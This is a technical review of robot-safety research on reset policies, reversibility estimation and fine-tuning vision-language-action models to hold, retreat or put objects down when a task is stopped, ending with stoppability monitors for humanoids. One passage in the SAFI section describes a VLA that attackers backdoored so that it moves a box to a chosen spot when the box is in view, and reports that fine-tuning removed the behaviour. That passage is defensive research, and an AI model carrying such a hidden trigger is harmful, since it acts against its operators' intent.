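Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. The forward policy, which corresponds to the task policy, earns the ordinary task reward. The reset policy earns a reward that is high in states where the task usually begins. For an arm that pushes a puck, this reward depends on how close the puck is to its starting place. Training repeats the following cycle:

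1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The software computes the reset policy's Q-value for that action, which estimates how well a reset would go if the robot took it.
3. If the Q-value is below a threshold, Q_min, the robot does not take the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. Otherwise the robot takes the action, and the forward policy proposes another.
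4. The reset policy also takes over when the forward policy runs out of time. It then tries to return everything to the start.
5. If N resets in a row have failed, a person puts everything back. This is a hard reset.

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that if the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the Q-value is the probability that the reset will succeed. Apart from the effect of discounting, this is close to stoppability, where the safe end state is the starting state.

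Early in training, the Q-values for unfamiliar states can be badly wrong, so Eysenbach and colleagues train an ensemble of Q-functions and compare three ways of using their estimates. The optimistic rule aborts only if every estimate is below the threshold, the realist rule if the average is below it, and the pessimistic rule if any estimate is. Suppose three Q-functions give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as the chance of getting the glass back onto the shelf. Only the pessimistic rule aborts at a threshold of 0.4, while the realist rule also aborts at 0.6.

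### Fewer hard resets in simulation

The simplest test was a small grid in which the robot could enter some squares but never leave them. Raising the threshold Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task. A robot that has to stop safely would need a much higher threshold, because 0.4 still allows actions after which the reset may fail six times in ten.

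Eysenbach and colleagues also tested simulated robots with continuous movement. An arm that could knock its puck out of reach eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half the hard resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A two-legged runner called the cheetah, which could run off a cliff, needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a substantially higher reward. Under ordinary training, the cheetah wasted much of its time at the bottom of the cliff, waiting for a reset.

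Of the three ensemble rules, only the optimistic one explored efficiently on the grid, and the other two failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. The choice of rule made little difference on the continuous tasks. Using an ensemble mattered more, because with a single Q-function the arm failed to learn to push the puck and still needed many hard resets.

Allowing four reset attempts instead of one cut the arm's hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, but reduced the reward by up to a quarter. Extra attempts are less useful when stopping a robot, because it can't try again after a glass has hit the floor the way it can while a puck is still on the table.

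The most useful result for teaching a robot to put an object down may come from a task in which the forward policy pulled a peg out of a hole and the reset policy had to insert it again, a reversal of the usual roles. At first, early aborts stopped the forward policy when the peg was barely out of the hole, so the reset policy began with easy insertions. As it improved, the aborts came when the peg was further away, and the insertions became harder. A policy that practised only insertion, without this gradual start, never learned the task. A developer could teach a robot to return a glass in the same way, by letting the task policy lift it a centimetre at first and carry it further as the reset policy improves.

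### Learning which actions are irreversible

Leave No Trace detects an irreversible state only indirectly, after several resets have failed. Later methods estimate reversibility directly. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) trains a network, without human labels, to put pairs of recorded events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably separates them. For example, recordings may show a whole glass before a broken one but never the reverse. One motive for this work, according to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, is to avoid actions that might break a robot's components.

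Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, use human labels, but very few of them. They call a state irreversible if the robot cannot get from it back to its starting states. Every state later in the recording is then irreversible too, so a person can find the first irreversible state by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that must contain it, and so on. A recording of 1,000 steps takes about ten checks. In a simulated maze, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states.

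A classifier trained on these labels predicts when the robot is stuck, and the robot then asks for help. In simulation, the robot asked for help 80 times while training to place a mug and 124 times while training to insert a peg, far less often than with Leave No Trace or the method based on chronological order.

This labelling shortcut would not work for stoppability, because a state with high stoppability can follow one with low stoppability. Suppose a robot is holding a glass beyond the shelf's edge, and a particular fallback policy cannot bring it back. If the task policy happens to carry the glass back over the shelf, the fallback policy can then set it down. A developer who checked only the later state would wrongly conclude that the earlier one also had high stoppability.

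*Learning to Undo* (2025) measures how often the robot returns. After taking action a in state s, the software waits up to K steps and records y = 1 if the robot gets back to s and y = 0 if it does not. It then updates its estimate Φ:

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Φ(s, a) + α y

With a small learning rate α and enough visits, Φ approaches the probability that the robot returns within K steps, which can be much lower than the probability that it would return if it tried. A robot that sets a glass down and moves on to another job has no reason to pick the glass up again, so Φ would rate the put-down as irreversible even though the robot could undo it.

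### Reset policies for VLAs and physical robots

The 2017 experiments trained small networks from scratch, and their results have not carried over easily to VLAs. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a VLA on simulated pick-and-place tasks. When they reset the scene only once every 32 tasks, the model succeeded in 14% of test trials. Following Leave No Trace, they also trained it to move each object back to a valid part of the table. This worked no better, because learning to reset was as inefficient as learning the tasks, and the robot could still push objects out of reach while it learned. A scripted check that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or moved out of reach raised the success rate to 64%.

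Wu and colleagues also found that returning only the arm to its usual pose between tasks raised success by 10 to 25 percentage points, because the demonstrations used to train VLAs typically start from a fixed pose. Resetting the arm helps a robot learn, but it does not determine what happens to an object in the gripper.

On physical robots, developers now mostly teach resets through demonstrations. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests robot policies around the clock and must reset the scene after each attempt. The researchers recorded about 100 demonstrations per scene, starting from the results of both successful and failed attempts, and used them to fine-tune an existing policy to do the resets. A small WidowX arm that opened and closed a drawer then completed about 850 test attempts in 24 hours, and a person had to intervene only three times. However,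 a drawer is relatively easy to reset because it cannot fall or spill. The system also used separate software for safety, rather than the reset policy, to keep the arm inside a boundary and check its motors.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboClaw*, gave a two-armed robot a reset policy for each of four tasks, such as placing a bottle of lotion or inserting a lipstick into a slot. The resets succeeded in 36 to 43 of 50 trials, depending on the task. The researchers had deliberately chosen resets that were easier than the tasks. The lipstick reset worked in 43 trials, whereas the first policy for inserting the lipstick worked in 2. A reset policy for a glass might well do worse, because setting a glass down takes more care than picking it up.

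Longer tasks are harder to undo because they can stop in more states. *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on a Franka arm that put fruit in a drawer or cookware on a stove. The first, which used one reset policy per task, as in AutoEval, restored the scene in 52% of 100 attempts. The second, the paper's own system, HALTER, restored it in 76%. HALTER uses a language model to choose and order short skills from a library, such as closing the drawer or putting the pan back. On three new tasks with the same objects, HALTER restored 74.7% of the scenes without further training, compared with 1.3% for the single policies. It was weakest on a task involving a stock pot, which had the longest resets, and restored 48% of those scenes.

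HALTER also keeps a record of where objects go during the task. If the robot has shut a lemon in a drawer, a camera image taken at the end no longer shows where the lemon is. In tests on one drawer task, resets succeeded 88% of the time when HALTER updated this record at least every five seconds, but only 48% at the slowest update rate. A robot that may have to undo its work at any moment therefore needs to track its actions from the start.

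The order of the steps matters too. In *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans the task and its reversal together, and the reversal undoes the last step first. If a robot has put a cube in a box and closed the lid, it has to open the lid before it can take the cube out. Each added step makes failure more likely. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe fully reliable resetting as an open challenge. Their simulated success rates do not measure how reliably the robot resets the scene, because the simulator restored it between attempts.

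These systems were built to collect data or test policies, so they start a reset after an attempt has ended. RoboClaw's resets follow a successful task, and most of HALTER's skills assume that the object is resting somewhere, such as on the table or the stove. But a refusal can come while the glass is in the air and the arm is moving. AutoEval, RoboClaw and HALTER also lack the early abort, which interrupts a task when a reset is becoming unlikely to succeed. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence about whether a robot could undo a half-finished task.

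The aim of a reset can also conflict with safety. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a robot that resets directly to the start of the hardest part of a task, such as the moment before it inserts a pin, to practise that part more often. This could be one of the worst states for a robot to stop in.

### Why reversible does not mean safe

Eysenbach and colleagues reason that reversible actions are safe because the robot can always undo them. This rule is sensible for a robot that has to keep practising, but it is unreliable for preventing harm, since a reversible action can still cause harm and an irreversible one can be harmless.

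A robot can do harm while returning objects to their starting state. For example, an arm might crush someone's fingers against a shelf while returning a glass. If the reward depends only on where the glass ends up, the reset still counts as a success. The developer can correct this by ending the attempt with a reward of zero whenever the robot enters the failure set.

Undoing a step can also be more dangerous than the step itself. Suppose a robot puts a pan of oil on a stove and lights the burner, and someone tells it to stop five minutes later. Reversing the steps would mean turning off the burner and carrying the pan back to the counter. The robot should turn off the burner but leave the pan where it is, because the oil was cold when the robot first moved it and could now cause serious burns. HALTER's library includes a skill for moving a pan off the stove, and its planner works from the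 positions of objects and the relations between them, such as "on" and "in". Unless a developer added temperature to that information, the planner could not distinguish a hot pan from a cold one.

Conversely, many irreversible acts are harmless. Cracking an egg is irreversible, but a person who asks for an omelette wants the robot to do it. With a strict threshold, Leave No Trace would stop the robot just before it cracked the egg. Similarly, in one of Eysenbach and colleagues' grid examples, two goals were equally rewarding but the robot could not leave one of them, and the early aborts kept it away from that one. Yet the robot can stop safely after cracking the egg by setting down the bowl and the shell.

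Reversibility also does not measure how bad an outcome is. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every hard reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of hard reset its own penalty. That would help distinguish a puddle from a broken glass, but an injury belongs in the failure set however easy the cleanup is.

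Sometimes the starting state is unsafe. If a robot is removing a towel from a hot stove when it has to stop, undoing the task would put the towel back on the stove.

Even when the robot's starting point is safe, moving to a nearby resting place may be safer than going back. Suppose a robot has carried a glass across a kitchen, and each second of carrying it brings a 1% chance of an accident. A 12-second trip back to the shelf fails about 11% of the time, while a 3-second move to a clear counter fails about 3% of the time. Recovery RL likewise returns the robot to a nearby safe state instead of to its starting point.

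### When to use a reset policy

A reset policy is a good fallback early in a task, when the robot has moved one object a short distance and nothing else has changed. It is also useful when the robot cannot tell where else to put the object, because the object was resting safely in its original place a moment ago. The developer should check that the starting state was safe, that the original place is still clear, and that the object has not since become hot, full or fragile. The robot also needs working cameras and enough time for the return trip. If any of these conditions fails, setting the object down nearby or holding it still is usually better.

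A developer does not have to choose one of these in advance. The reset reward in Leave No Trace can cover any set of target states, so the set could include both the counter and the glass's original place on the shelf. The policy could then learn to return the glass to the shelf when the shelf is close and otherwise put it on the counter.

Early aborts would still be useful with this wider target. They could keep the task policy from carrying the glass to places from which the robot could no longer put it down safely, even before anyone asks the robot to stop. But some tasks require the robot to pass through states where it can't stop safely. While pouring, it may be unable to stop without spilling, so a strict threshold would prevent it from ever starting to pour. The developer could allow a lower threshold for that step and have the robot check that the glass is over the right container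 before tilting it.

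## Fine-tuning a vision-language-action model to hold, retreat or put down

A reset policy is normally a separate network that takes control from the task policy. A developer can instead fine-tune the VLA so that one network carries out permitted tasks and stops safely during a forbidden one. The most direct attempt so far is State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), which Liu and colleagues used to teach a simulated arm to hold still.

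Earlier methods for removing a skill from a VLA can appear to work when they have not. Liu and colleagues used several of them to try to remove the skill of turning on a stove. Some of the resulting models never turned on the stove when they controlled the arm from the start. But when one of these models took over after the original model had begun the task, it turned on the stove in nearly every run after an early takeover and in every run after a later one. Liu and colleagues compare this to language models that refuse a harmful request but continue a harmful answer when given its opening words.

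### How SAFI builds its training targets

SAFI first checks whether holding still is a suitable response. A script stops the arm partway through the forbidden task and holds it there. The task qualifies only if the hold prevents completion and causes no physical incident, such as a dropped object.

Liu and colleagues then take demonstrations of the forbidden task and change only the actions. The camera images, joint readings and instruction stay the same. Their model, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts chunks of eight actions. SAFI replaces every action in a chunk with the same target:

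Āₖ = (h, g₁) for k = 1, …, 8

Here h is the command for no arm movement, and g₁ is the first gripper command in the original chunk. The target keeps the gripper closed if it was holding a bottle and open if it had not yet reached the bottle. Earlier work on no-action fine-tuning used similar targets for instructions that contain no task, whereas SAFI keeps the real instruction.

The command for no movement is not simply a row of zeros, because the model works with rescaled numbers. For each direction of movement, the software finds the values q₀₁ and q₉₉ that cut off the lowest and highest 1% of the training data, and maps them to −1 and 1. No movement then becomes

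h = 2(0 − q₀₁)/(q₉₉ − q₀₁) − 1

For example, if q₀₁ is −0.6 and q₉₉ is 0.9, h is −0.2. Using 0 instead would train the arm to move by 0.15 at every step, so it would creep in one direction when it should hold still.

Training minimises the sum of two average errors:

L = average of |Â − Ā| on the forbidden task + average of |Â − A| on permitted tasks

Â is the chunk the model predicts, Ā is the holding target, and A is what the demonstrator did. The first term teaches the model to hold, and the second keeps it from holding all the time. Liu and colleagues tried leaving out each term separately in two of the three groups of tasks. Without the first, the model still completed at least 99.7% of the forbidden tasks after takeover. Without the second, it completed no permitted tasks.

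Training takes 300 updates, or about 12 minutes on one H100 graphics processor running two such jobs at once. The fine-tuned model takes no longer than the original to choose an action. But each forbidden task in the main experiments needed its own fine-tuned model, so the developer has to know what to forbid before training.

### The takeover test

Liu and colleagues tested SAFI on 11 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The original model begins each task, and the fine-tuned model takes over either ten steps after the first command to close the gripper (early) or halfway between that point and completion (middle). The simulator restores the same states for every method, with up to 40 runs for each task and takeover point.

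The table shows averages over the three groups of tasks. The columns for runs from the start and for permitted tasks show averages of the rates Liu and colleagues report for each group.

| Method | Forbidden task completed from the start | Completed after takeover | Physical incidents after takeover | Success on permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
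| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 11.7% | 27.5% | 40.4% |
| NPO-RT | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| RMU | 39.9% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 97.5% |
| VLA-Forget | 0.4% | 30.9% | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| Home-return training | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| SAFI | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

NPO-RT is the clearest example of why the takeover matters. When tested from the start, it almost never does the forbidden task and is as good as ever at the others. After a takeover, it completes the forbidden task in nearly a third of runs, which a developer who tested it only from the start would miss.

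The five methods between the original model and home-return training all come from research on unlearning, which tries to remove a skill or a piece of knowledge from a trained network. Gradient ascent increases the model's error on demonstrations of the forbidden task. Gradient difference and NPO-RT combine a penalty of this kind with practice on permitted tasks. RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the forbidden task, and VLA-Forget edits parts of the network in stages. (Liu and colleagues had to adapt VLA-Forget, and their version's outputs changed when they reloaded the saved model, so its figures are a weak guide to the original method.)

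None of these methods specifies what the arm should do instead of the forbidden task. Under gradient ascent, the arm's commands reached the controller's limits in every run. In the two groups where Liu and colleagues tracked the held object, it ended up an average of 64 centimetres from its position at takeover. The arm usually left the task unfinished, but it could have hurt someone standing nearby.

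The original model's incident rate of 12.1% probably overstates how often it did something dangerous. In the tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket, every incident happened in a run where the model completed the task, so some ordinary releases into the basket may have counted as drops.

### Training on the states where a stop may begin

SAFI assigns holding targets to the whole demonstration. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues trained a version only on chunks that end before the gripper starts to close. When run from the start, this version never did the forbidden task, but after takeover it completed 100% of the tasks in one group and 98.7% in the other. When they instead trained on the same number of chunks spread over the whole demonstration, completion after takeover fell to 0.6% in both groups, so the position of the training states mattered far more than their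 number.

Training only on states after the gripper began to close worked better than full SAFI in this test. Completion after takeover was 0% in both groups, compared with 3.4% and 0.3% for full SAFI, and success on permitted tasks was about the same. The gripper targets may help explain this. Before a grasp, the target is an open gripper, so full SAFI also learns to command an open gripper in many states that look much like states where the arm is holding something.

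### Why home-return training dropped the bottle

Home-return training also teaches the model an alternative action, returning the arm to its home pose. It follows an idea from *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), in which the robot in the refusal demonstrations approaches the hazard and then goes back to a resting pose. In the version Liu and colleagues built for comparison, a controller interrupts the task, keeps the last gripper command and steers the arm home. The VLA learns to imitate this, along with the permitted tasks.

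Nearly all the failures came from two tasks. The model turned on the stove in 97.5% of runs after an early takeover and in all runs after a middle one. When it took over halfway through placing the wine bottle, 65% of runs included a physical incident, compared with none when it took over early. Excluding the stove task, the average completion rate after takeover was below 1%.

The stove result is weak evidence about whether going home is a good response. The controller interrupted the home-return training runs before the arm touched the stove, so the model had no examples of backing away from a knob it was already turning. SAFI had targets for every stage. The two models therefore differed both in the response they learned and in the stages at which they learned it. On the group of tasks that involve moving a bowl to a plate, home-return training did better than SAFI, with no forbidden completions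 and no incidents.

The bottle is more worrying, because those training interruptions did come late in the task. The controller opened the gripper in the demonstrations that reset the arm, which may have taught the model to let go. Moving a held object is also riskier than keeping it still. In the two groups where Liu and colleagues tracked the object, it moved an average of 28 centimetres with home-return training and 3 with SAFI.

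### What SAFI adds to a scripted hold

SAFI's results look less impressive beside the script's. Liu and colleagues included a task only if a scripted hold stopped it without an incident, which excluded every task in which holding still would go wrong. The script also held objects stiller, leaving them an average of 1.3 centimetres from their position at takeover, compared with 3.1 centimetres for SAFI.

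Liu and colleagues also tested longer holds by extending the middle takeovers in the bowl tasks from 220 actions to 440 (22 seconds at 20 commands per second). On three of the four tasks, SAFI kept its grip throughout. On the fourth, the gripper was still touching the bowl in 72.5% of runs after 220 actions but in only 32.5% after 440, and the share of runs that completed the forbidden task rose from 27.5% to 37.5%. The script kept hold of the bowl in every run. A network's predictions are never exactly zero, so small movements can add up over hundreds of steps.

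These runs also show that a count of zero incidents can mean little. By the end, the gripper had lost contact with the bowl in 67.5% of runs on that task. Even if that figure includes every run that completed the task, at least 30% of runs ended with the bowl out of the gripper but not in its forbidden place. None of these counted as an incident, because the bowl had to drop more than 10 centimetres to count.

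SAFI mainly adds the ability to recognise when to hold. The model identifies the forbidden task from its instruction and images, so it needs no stop signal from a separate monitor. If a monitor already decides that the arm must stop, the developer can run the script, which is simpler and steadier. Liu and colleagues also tested SAFI on a model that attackers had sabotaged so that it moved a particular box to a chosen part of the table when the box was in view. The instructions were the same with and without the box, so the model had to rely on the images. SAFI reduced the attack's success rate after takeover from 87.5% to zero, and the model still completed 96% of ordinary tasks. However, home-return training and RMU also reduced the attack's success rate to zero, without incidents.

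Liu and colleagues tested one VLA architecture with one training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. A second seed might give noticeably different results. They did not use a physical robot, where a glass can slip during a hold or someone can bump the arm. The new model also always began with a fresh chunk of actions, whereas a real robot might still be carrying out the previous chunk.

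### Retreating along a known path

Where holding still is unsafe, the arm may have to retreat, and it can return to a position on its own recent path. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a retreat to a VLA without retraining it. A second network predicts how likely a collision or a dropped object is in the near future, and how soon. About once a second, a small controller chooses whether to continue, save the arm's current position as a safe waypoint, or move back to a saved one. Before moving back, it plans a path and checks it for collisions.

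Lou and colleagues tested this on 24 LIBERO tasks with 16 runs each. With the VLA π0, the share of runs in which the arm collided, got stuck or moved out of control fell from 20.8% to 5.2%. The share in which an object fell or was knocked over went from 30.2% to 6.8%, while task success stayed at about 59%. Moving back was important, since the two rates only fell to 16.6% and 13.5% when the VLA just chose a new action from where it was. On three tasks with physical arms, the full system reduced hazards by about 78%.

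A developer could record SafeLoop's retreats and use them as training targets for stopping, but a saved waypoint describes only the arm. If the robot saved the waypoint before picking up a glass, returning to it while holding the glass may be unsafe. SafeLoop also cannot undo irreversible changes to the scene, and it resumes the task after each retreat.

Targets can also come from the shape of the surroundings. *CarryOn* describes a retreat that moves the hand away from the nearest point on an obstacle and slightly upward. This rule needs no stored path, so a simulator could use it to generate a retreat from almost any state. It suits an empty hand better than one holding a full glass under a shelf.

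The gripper's behavior needs as much care as the arm's path. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) gives a language model a set of robot commands, and the description of the return-home command warns against using it while carrying an object. The equivalent command in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) returns the arm home and opens the gripper fully. A developer who used that command to generate training data from interrupted tasks could teach the vision-language-action model to drop things.

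### Putting an object back by reversing the demonstration

VLAs often stop responding to new instructions partway through a task, so telling one to put an object down may not work. *Causeway* (2026) reports tests of OpenVLA-OFT, the same model that Liu and colleagues used. At the starting pose, the model could carry out all ten instructions. As it approached an object, most instructions about other objects stopped working. With some objects, only one instruction still worked at the end.

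Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, trained a model to handle such changes, and it comes closest to a learned put-down. They start with ordinary demonstrations, pair each one with an instruction for a different task, and change the target actions. If the gripper is touching the object, the target is the demonstration in reverse:

aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …, aₜ₋ₖ

The arm then retraces its path, and the gripper opens where it originally closed. If the gripper is not touching anything, the target is a straight movement to the starting pose of the new task. The model predicts both which case applies and its next actions. Nobody has to record new demonstrations.

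Li and colleagues changed the instruction while the robot was in contact with an object. The model had to deal with the first object properly and then complete the new task. In simulation, it did so in 50.9% of trials, compared with 8.3% for π0 and 11.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. On two physical workstations with Franka arms, it succeeded in 95.1% and 96.5% of trials, whereas π0 never succeeded. Ordinary models often dropped the object or ignored the new instruction. A trial also failed if the second task went wrong, so the model must have put the first object back properly at least as often as it succeeded overall.

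Reversal works here because each action is a joint position. Many models, including the one Liu and colleagues used, command changes in position instead, so the developer would also have to reverse the direction of each movement. Some movements also do not reverse well. If the demonstrator lifted a glass at 20 centimetres per second, the reversed movement sets it down at the same speed, four times the limit in the earlier specification. If the glass has slipped a centimetre in the gripper, it will hit the shelf before the arm reaches the old position. The arm will also set the glass down on anything that someone has since put there, such as a plate.

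Errors about contact could also be serious. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to judge from wrist-camera images whether the gripper was touching an object, and combined its answers with the gripper's position. People checked a sample of the labels and found that 80.7% were right, which Li and colleagues consider good enough for their purpose. During a stop, however, if the model wrongly classified the gripper as empty, the robot could swing its arm away while still holding a full glass.

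### What put-down training data must contain

To teach the model to put an object down, a developer could keep SAFI's loss function and replace the holding target Ā with the next eight actions of a put-down, though producing those actions is the hard part.

Existing demonstrations contain the states needed to train a hold, because an arm that holds still remains in the state where it stopped. A put-down moves the robot into states that no demonstration contains, such as a glass halfway back to the shelf with the arm moving inward. Training a put-down therefore requires complete trajectories, from the interruption until the arm is clear of the object. As in reinforcement learning, these should start from many points in the task, including awkward ones. SAFI's results suggest that a model trained only on easy interruptions would continue the task after a difficult one.

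Each trajectory also needs a place to put the object. *A Robust Placeability Metric for Model-Free Unified Pick-and-Place Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to score candidate places. The object's centre of mass and its points of contact with the surface are uncertain, so the method samples many plausible combinations and checks whether the centre of mass lies above the area enclosed by the contact points in each one. If it does in 950 of 1,000 samples, the estimated probability that the object will stay put is 95%. The developer would then remove any place where putting the object down would complete the forbidden task, and any that the arm cannot reach safely.

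The training trajectories must be consistent about where the robot puts the glass down. Suppose there are clear counters to the left and right, equally far away, and half the trajectories go to each. SAFI's loss measures the error of a single predicted movement, so the model could learn a movement between the two and lower the glass into the gap. Holding doesn't have this problem because there is only one way to stay still. A fixed rule, such as always choosing the left when the distances are equal, would avoid it. The rule must also depend only on things the robot can observe. If the simulator chooses the right-hand counter because of a wet patch that the camera can't see, the model cannot learn when to make that choice.

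Finally, the robot has to release the object at the right time. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* gives a procedure for scripted robots. The arm moves down at most a set distance and stops as soon as it senses a force. The gripper opens only after that contact, and a camera then checks that the object is standing properly.

Contact with a surface may not be enough for a robot to let go of a fragile object safely. *TacGooseBumps (TacGB)* (2026) describes a robot that places a raw egg in an egg cup. The researchers trained one policy with an added touch sensor that detects sideways forces on the fingers, and one without it. Both placed the egg in all 25 trials, but the policy without the added sensor let go too early, and two of its five eggs developed visible cracks. With the sensor, the peak force signal in the cup was 66% lower, and the weight of the egg passed to the cup over 3.84 seconds instead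 of 0.99. A model trained only on camera images may not be able to learn this gradual release, because the images hardly change while the cup takes the weight.

The developer can then check the result automatically. *Placeit! A Framework for Learning Robot Object Placement Skills* (2025) counts an object as placed if it touches the supporting surface and hardly moves relative to it for a set time. A stop would also have to meet the other conditions in its specification.

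### Generating the data in simulation

Recording thousands of interrupted put-downs by hand would be slow and would break some glasses. Several systems already generate similar data automatically, though to help robots finish their tasks. *FailSafe* describes one that uses three simulated tasks: picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. A motion planner normally moves the arm through a series of poses. The system shifts or rotates one of these poses, or makes the arm pause, and keeps the run if the task then fails.

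It next pairs a pose from the failed run with one from a successful run and takes the difference between them as a candidate correction. To test it, the simulator moves the arm to the pose from the failed run, applies the correction and continues with the task. The correction enters the dataset only if the task then succeeds. This produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections.

The researchers used the data to fine-tune a vision-language model that works alongside a VLA. In new layouts, it distinguished failures from successes 91% of the time and identified the exact type of failure 84% of the time. Adding it raised the average success rate most for OpenVLA, the weakest of the three VLAs tested, from 14.7% to 37.3%. The rate rose from 78.7% to 82.7% for π0-FAST and from 90.7% to 98.7% for OpenVLA-OFT.

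Checking by replay would be just as useful for put-downs. The developer would only have to change the test so that a trajectory enters the dataset if the object ends up at rest in the target set and nothing fails on the way. But each of these corrections is a single change of pose. Setting down a glass takes a series of movements and a release at the right moment, so the search would have to produce whole trajectories.

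Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, generate longer recoveries for two-armed robots. Their simulation covers 46 tasks and produces each example in five steps:

1. A planner works out a successful run.
2. The software watches for a critical moment, such as a grasp or a lift.
3. It introduces an error, for example by opening the gripper during the lift.
4. The robot carries out the faulty movement and ends up in a bad state.
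5. The planner finds a way back from there and completes the task.

Of 16,912 attempts, the researchers kept 6,392 in which the recovery succeeded. On the physical robot, people created the bad states and steered the robot out of them by remote control.

A recording of a recovery includes the mistake that made it necessary, and a model that imitates the whole recording learns the mistake too. Liufu and colleagues therefore cut everything before the correction begins. In a towel-folding task on a physical robot, a model trained only on successful demonstrations succeeded in 40% of trials. Adding complete recordings of recoveries reduced this to 0%, while adding only the corrections left it at 40%. For a put-down, the developer should likewise start each training example at the interruption, so that the model doesn't also practise carrying the glass towards the power strip. *ARSTAG* (2026)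 also keeps the expert's successful continuations and leaves out the disturbances that preceded them.

In a second stage, Liufu and colleagues train the model on the full recordings, including the mistakes, with an extra input that rates each moment from 0 to 1. Successful runs and corrections get 1, and movements that led to an error get 0. In a run that never recovered, the rating is the estimated progress V multiplied by (1 − t/T)³, where t is the time so far and T is the length of the run. Halfway through, this is an eighth of V, so early movements count for much more than those just before the failure. When the robot is working, the input is always 1, which steers the model towards movements like those rated highly in training.

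In ten simulated tasks, Liufu and colleagues disrupted the grasp by holding the gripper open for about a second. In tidy scenes, the base model's average success rate was 15.0% and theirs was 37.0%. In randomly varied scenes, the rates were 15.4% and 43.0%. They also tested a physical robot on pouring water and folding a towel, with a person disturbing each attempt once. Success rose from 20% to 30% with the original 50 recoveries per task, and to 75% with four times as much recovery data. In the towel task, the larger dataset gave a success rate of 20% without the ratings and 70% with them.

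These results suggest that a few hundred recorded put-downs per task might be enough to be useful. However, after most of the errors in the simulation, the gripper is empty or holds the object badly and the robot has to grasp it again, but a stop often begins with a firm grip on an object that the robot must now release. The developer would therefore need to interrupt good runs as well as disturb them. *SimPT* (2026) could help provide realistic starting points because it runs the VLA in simulation and has an automated expert take over after the model's own failures.

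A developer could combine these methods by running the task policy in simulation, interrupting it at random moments and having a planner attempt a put-down from each one. If the planner succeeds, its trajectory becomes the training target. If it fails but a scripted hold works from the same state, the hold becomes the target. If both fail, the attempt can't be used to train the model to stop and is discarded. Liufu and colleagues discarded 62% of their attempts, and a put-down system might discard a similar share. The developer should still record where the failed attempts began, because those examples are needed to train a monitor to predict where a stop is likely to fail.

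## Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a put-down fails in simulation, a stop from the same state would probably fail on the real robot too. A monitor can learn to recognise such states while the robot works. The most detailed work on these monitors concerns humanoids, because they can fall over when they stop.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

Safety engineers normally treat a machine without power as safe, because it needs no energy or computation to stay still. But a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The fall is also harsher if the robot goes limp. In experiments on the Unitree G1 humanoid, *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found higher accelerations and joint forces when the motors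 produced no force than when the robot moved actively as it fell.

Stopping too abruptly can topple the robot as well. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it usually has to finish the step before stopping. In the work cell that Ding and colleagues built, a G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. The delays in detecting a person and sending the command bring the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. The standard for positioning safety sensors assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s. At that speed, someone could cover about 1.8 metres before the robot stopped, in a cell that measures only 3 metres by 1.5.

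Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's connection to the safety controller twelve times while it was moving. The robot reached a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are a good start, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

### The chance of success under one fallback policy

Sun and colleagues define stoppability for a single, fixed fallback policy π. With T as the target set, F as the failure set and H as the time limit, it is:

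V_π(s) = Pr( π brings sₜ into T at some t ≤ H, with sₖ outside F for all k ≤ t, starting from s )

A low value may mean that no policy could stop safely from that state, or only that π handles it badly. The difference doesn't matter to someone about to press the stop button, since π is the policy that will run. A monitor that estimated the reach-avoid set instead would classify some stops as safe that π cannot carry out.

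Sun and colleagues trained their fallback policy to bring a G1 to a standing pose from any starting position, but the policy had no information about the robot's surroundings. When the robot was leaning over a conveyor, the policy could swing an arm into it. In most of the failed stops in simulation, the legs stood still while the upper body hit something. A policy that first drew the arms back would probably succeed from many of the states where this one failed.

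When Sun and colleagues sampled states evenly over the task, the fallback policy failed from about 28% of them. A developer who sees a failure rate that high should probably improve the fallback policy before putting much effort into the monitor. Any change to the policy also changes V_π, so the monitor then needs new training data.

### How PRISM trains the monitor

Sun and colleagues call their training method PRISM. The robot's job is to take an object from a conveyor cart, walk to another area and release it. PRISM works as follows:

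1. The task policy does the job, and the software records the robot's states along the way.
2. A simulator starts from one of the recorded states, and the fallback policy takes over.
3. The software labels the state 1 if the robot reaches the standing pose in time without a failure on the way, and 0 otherwise.
4. A neural network learns to predict the label from the state.
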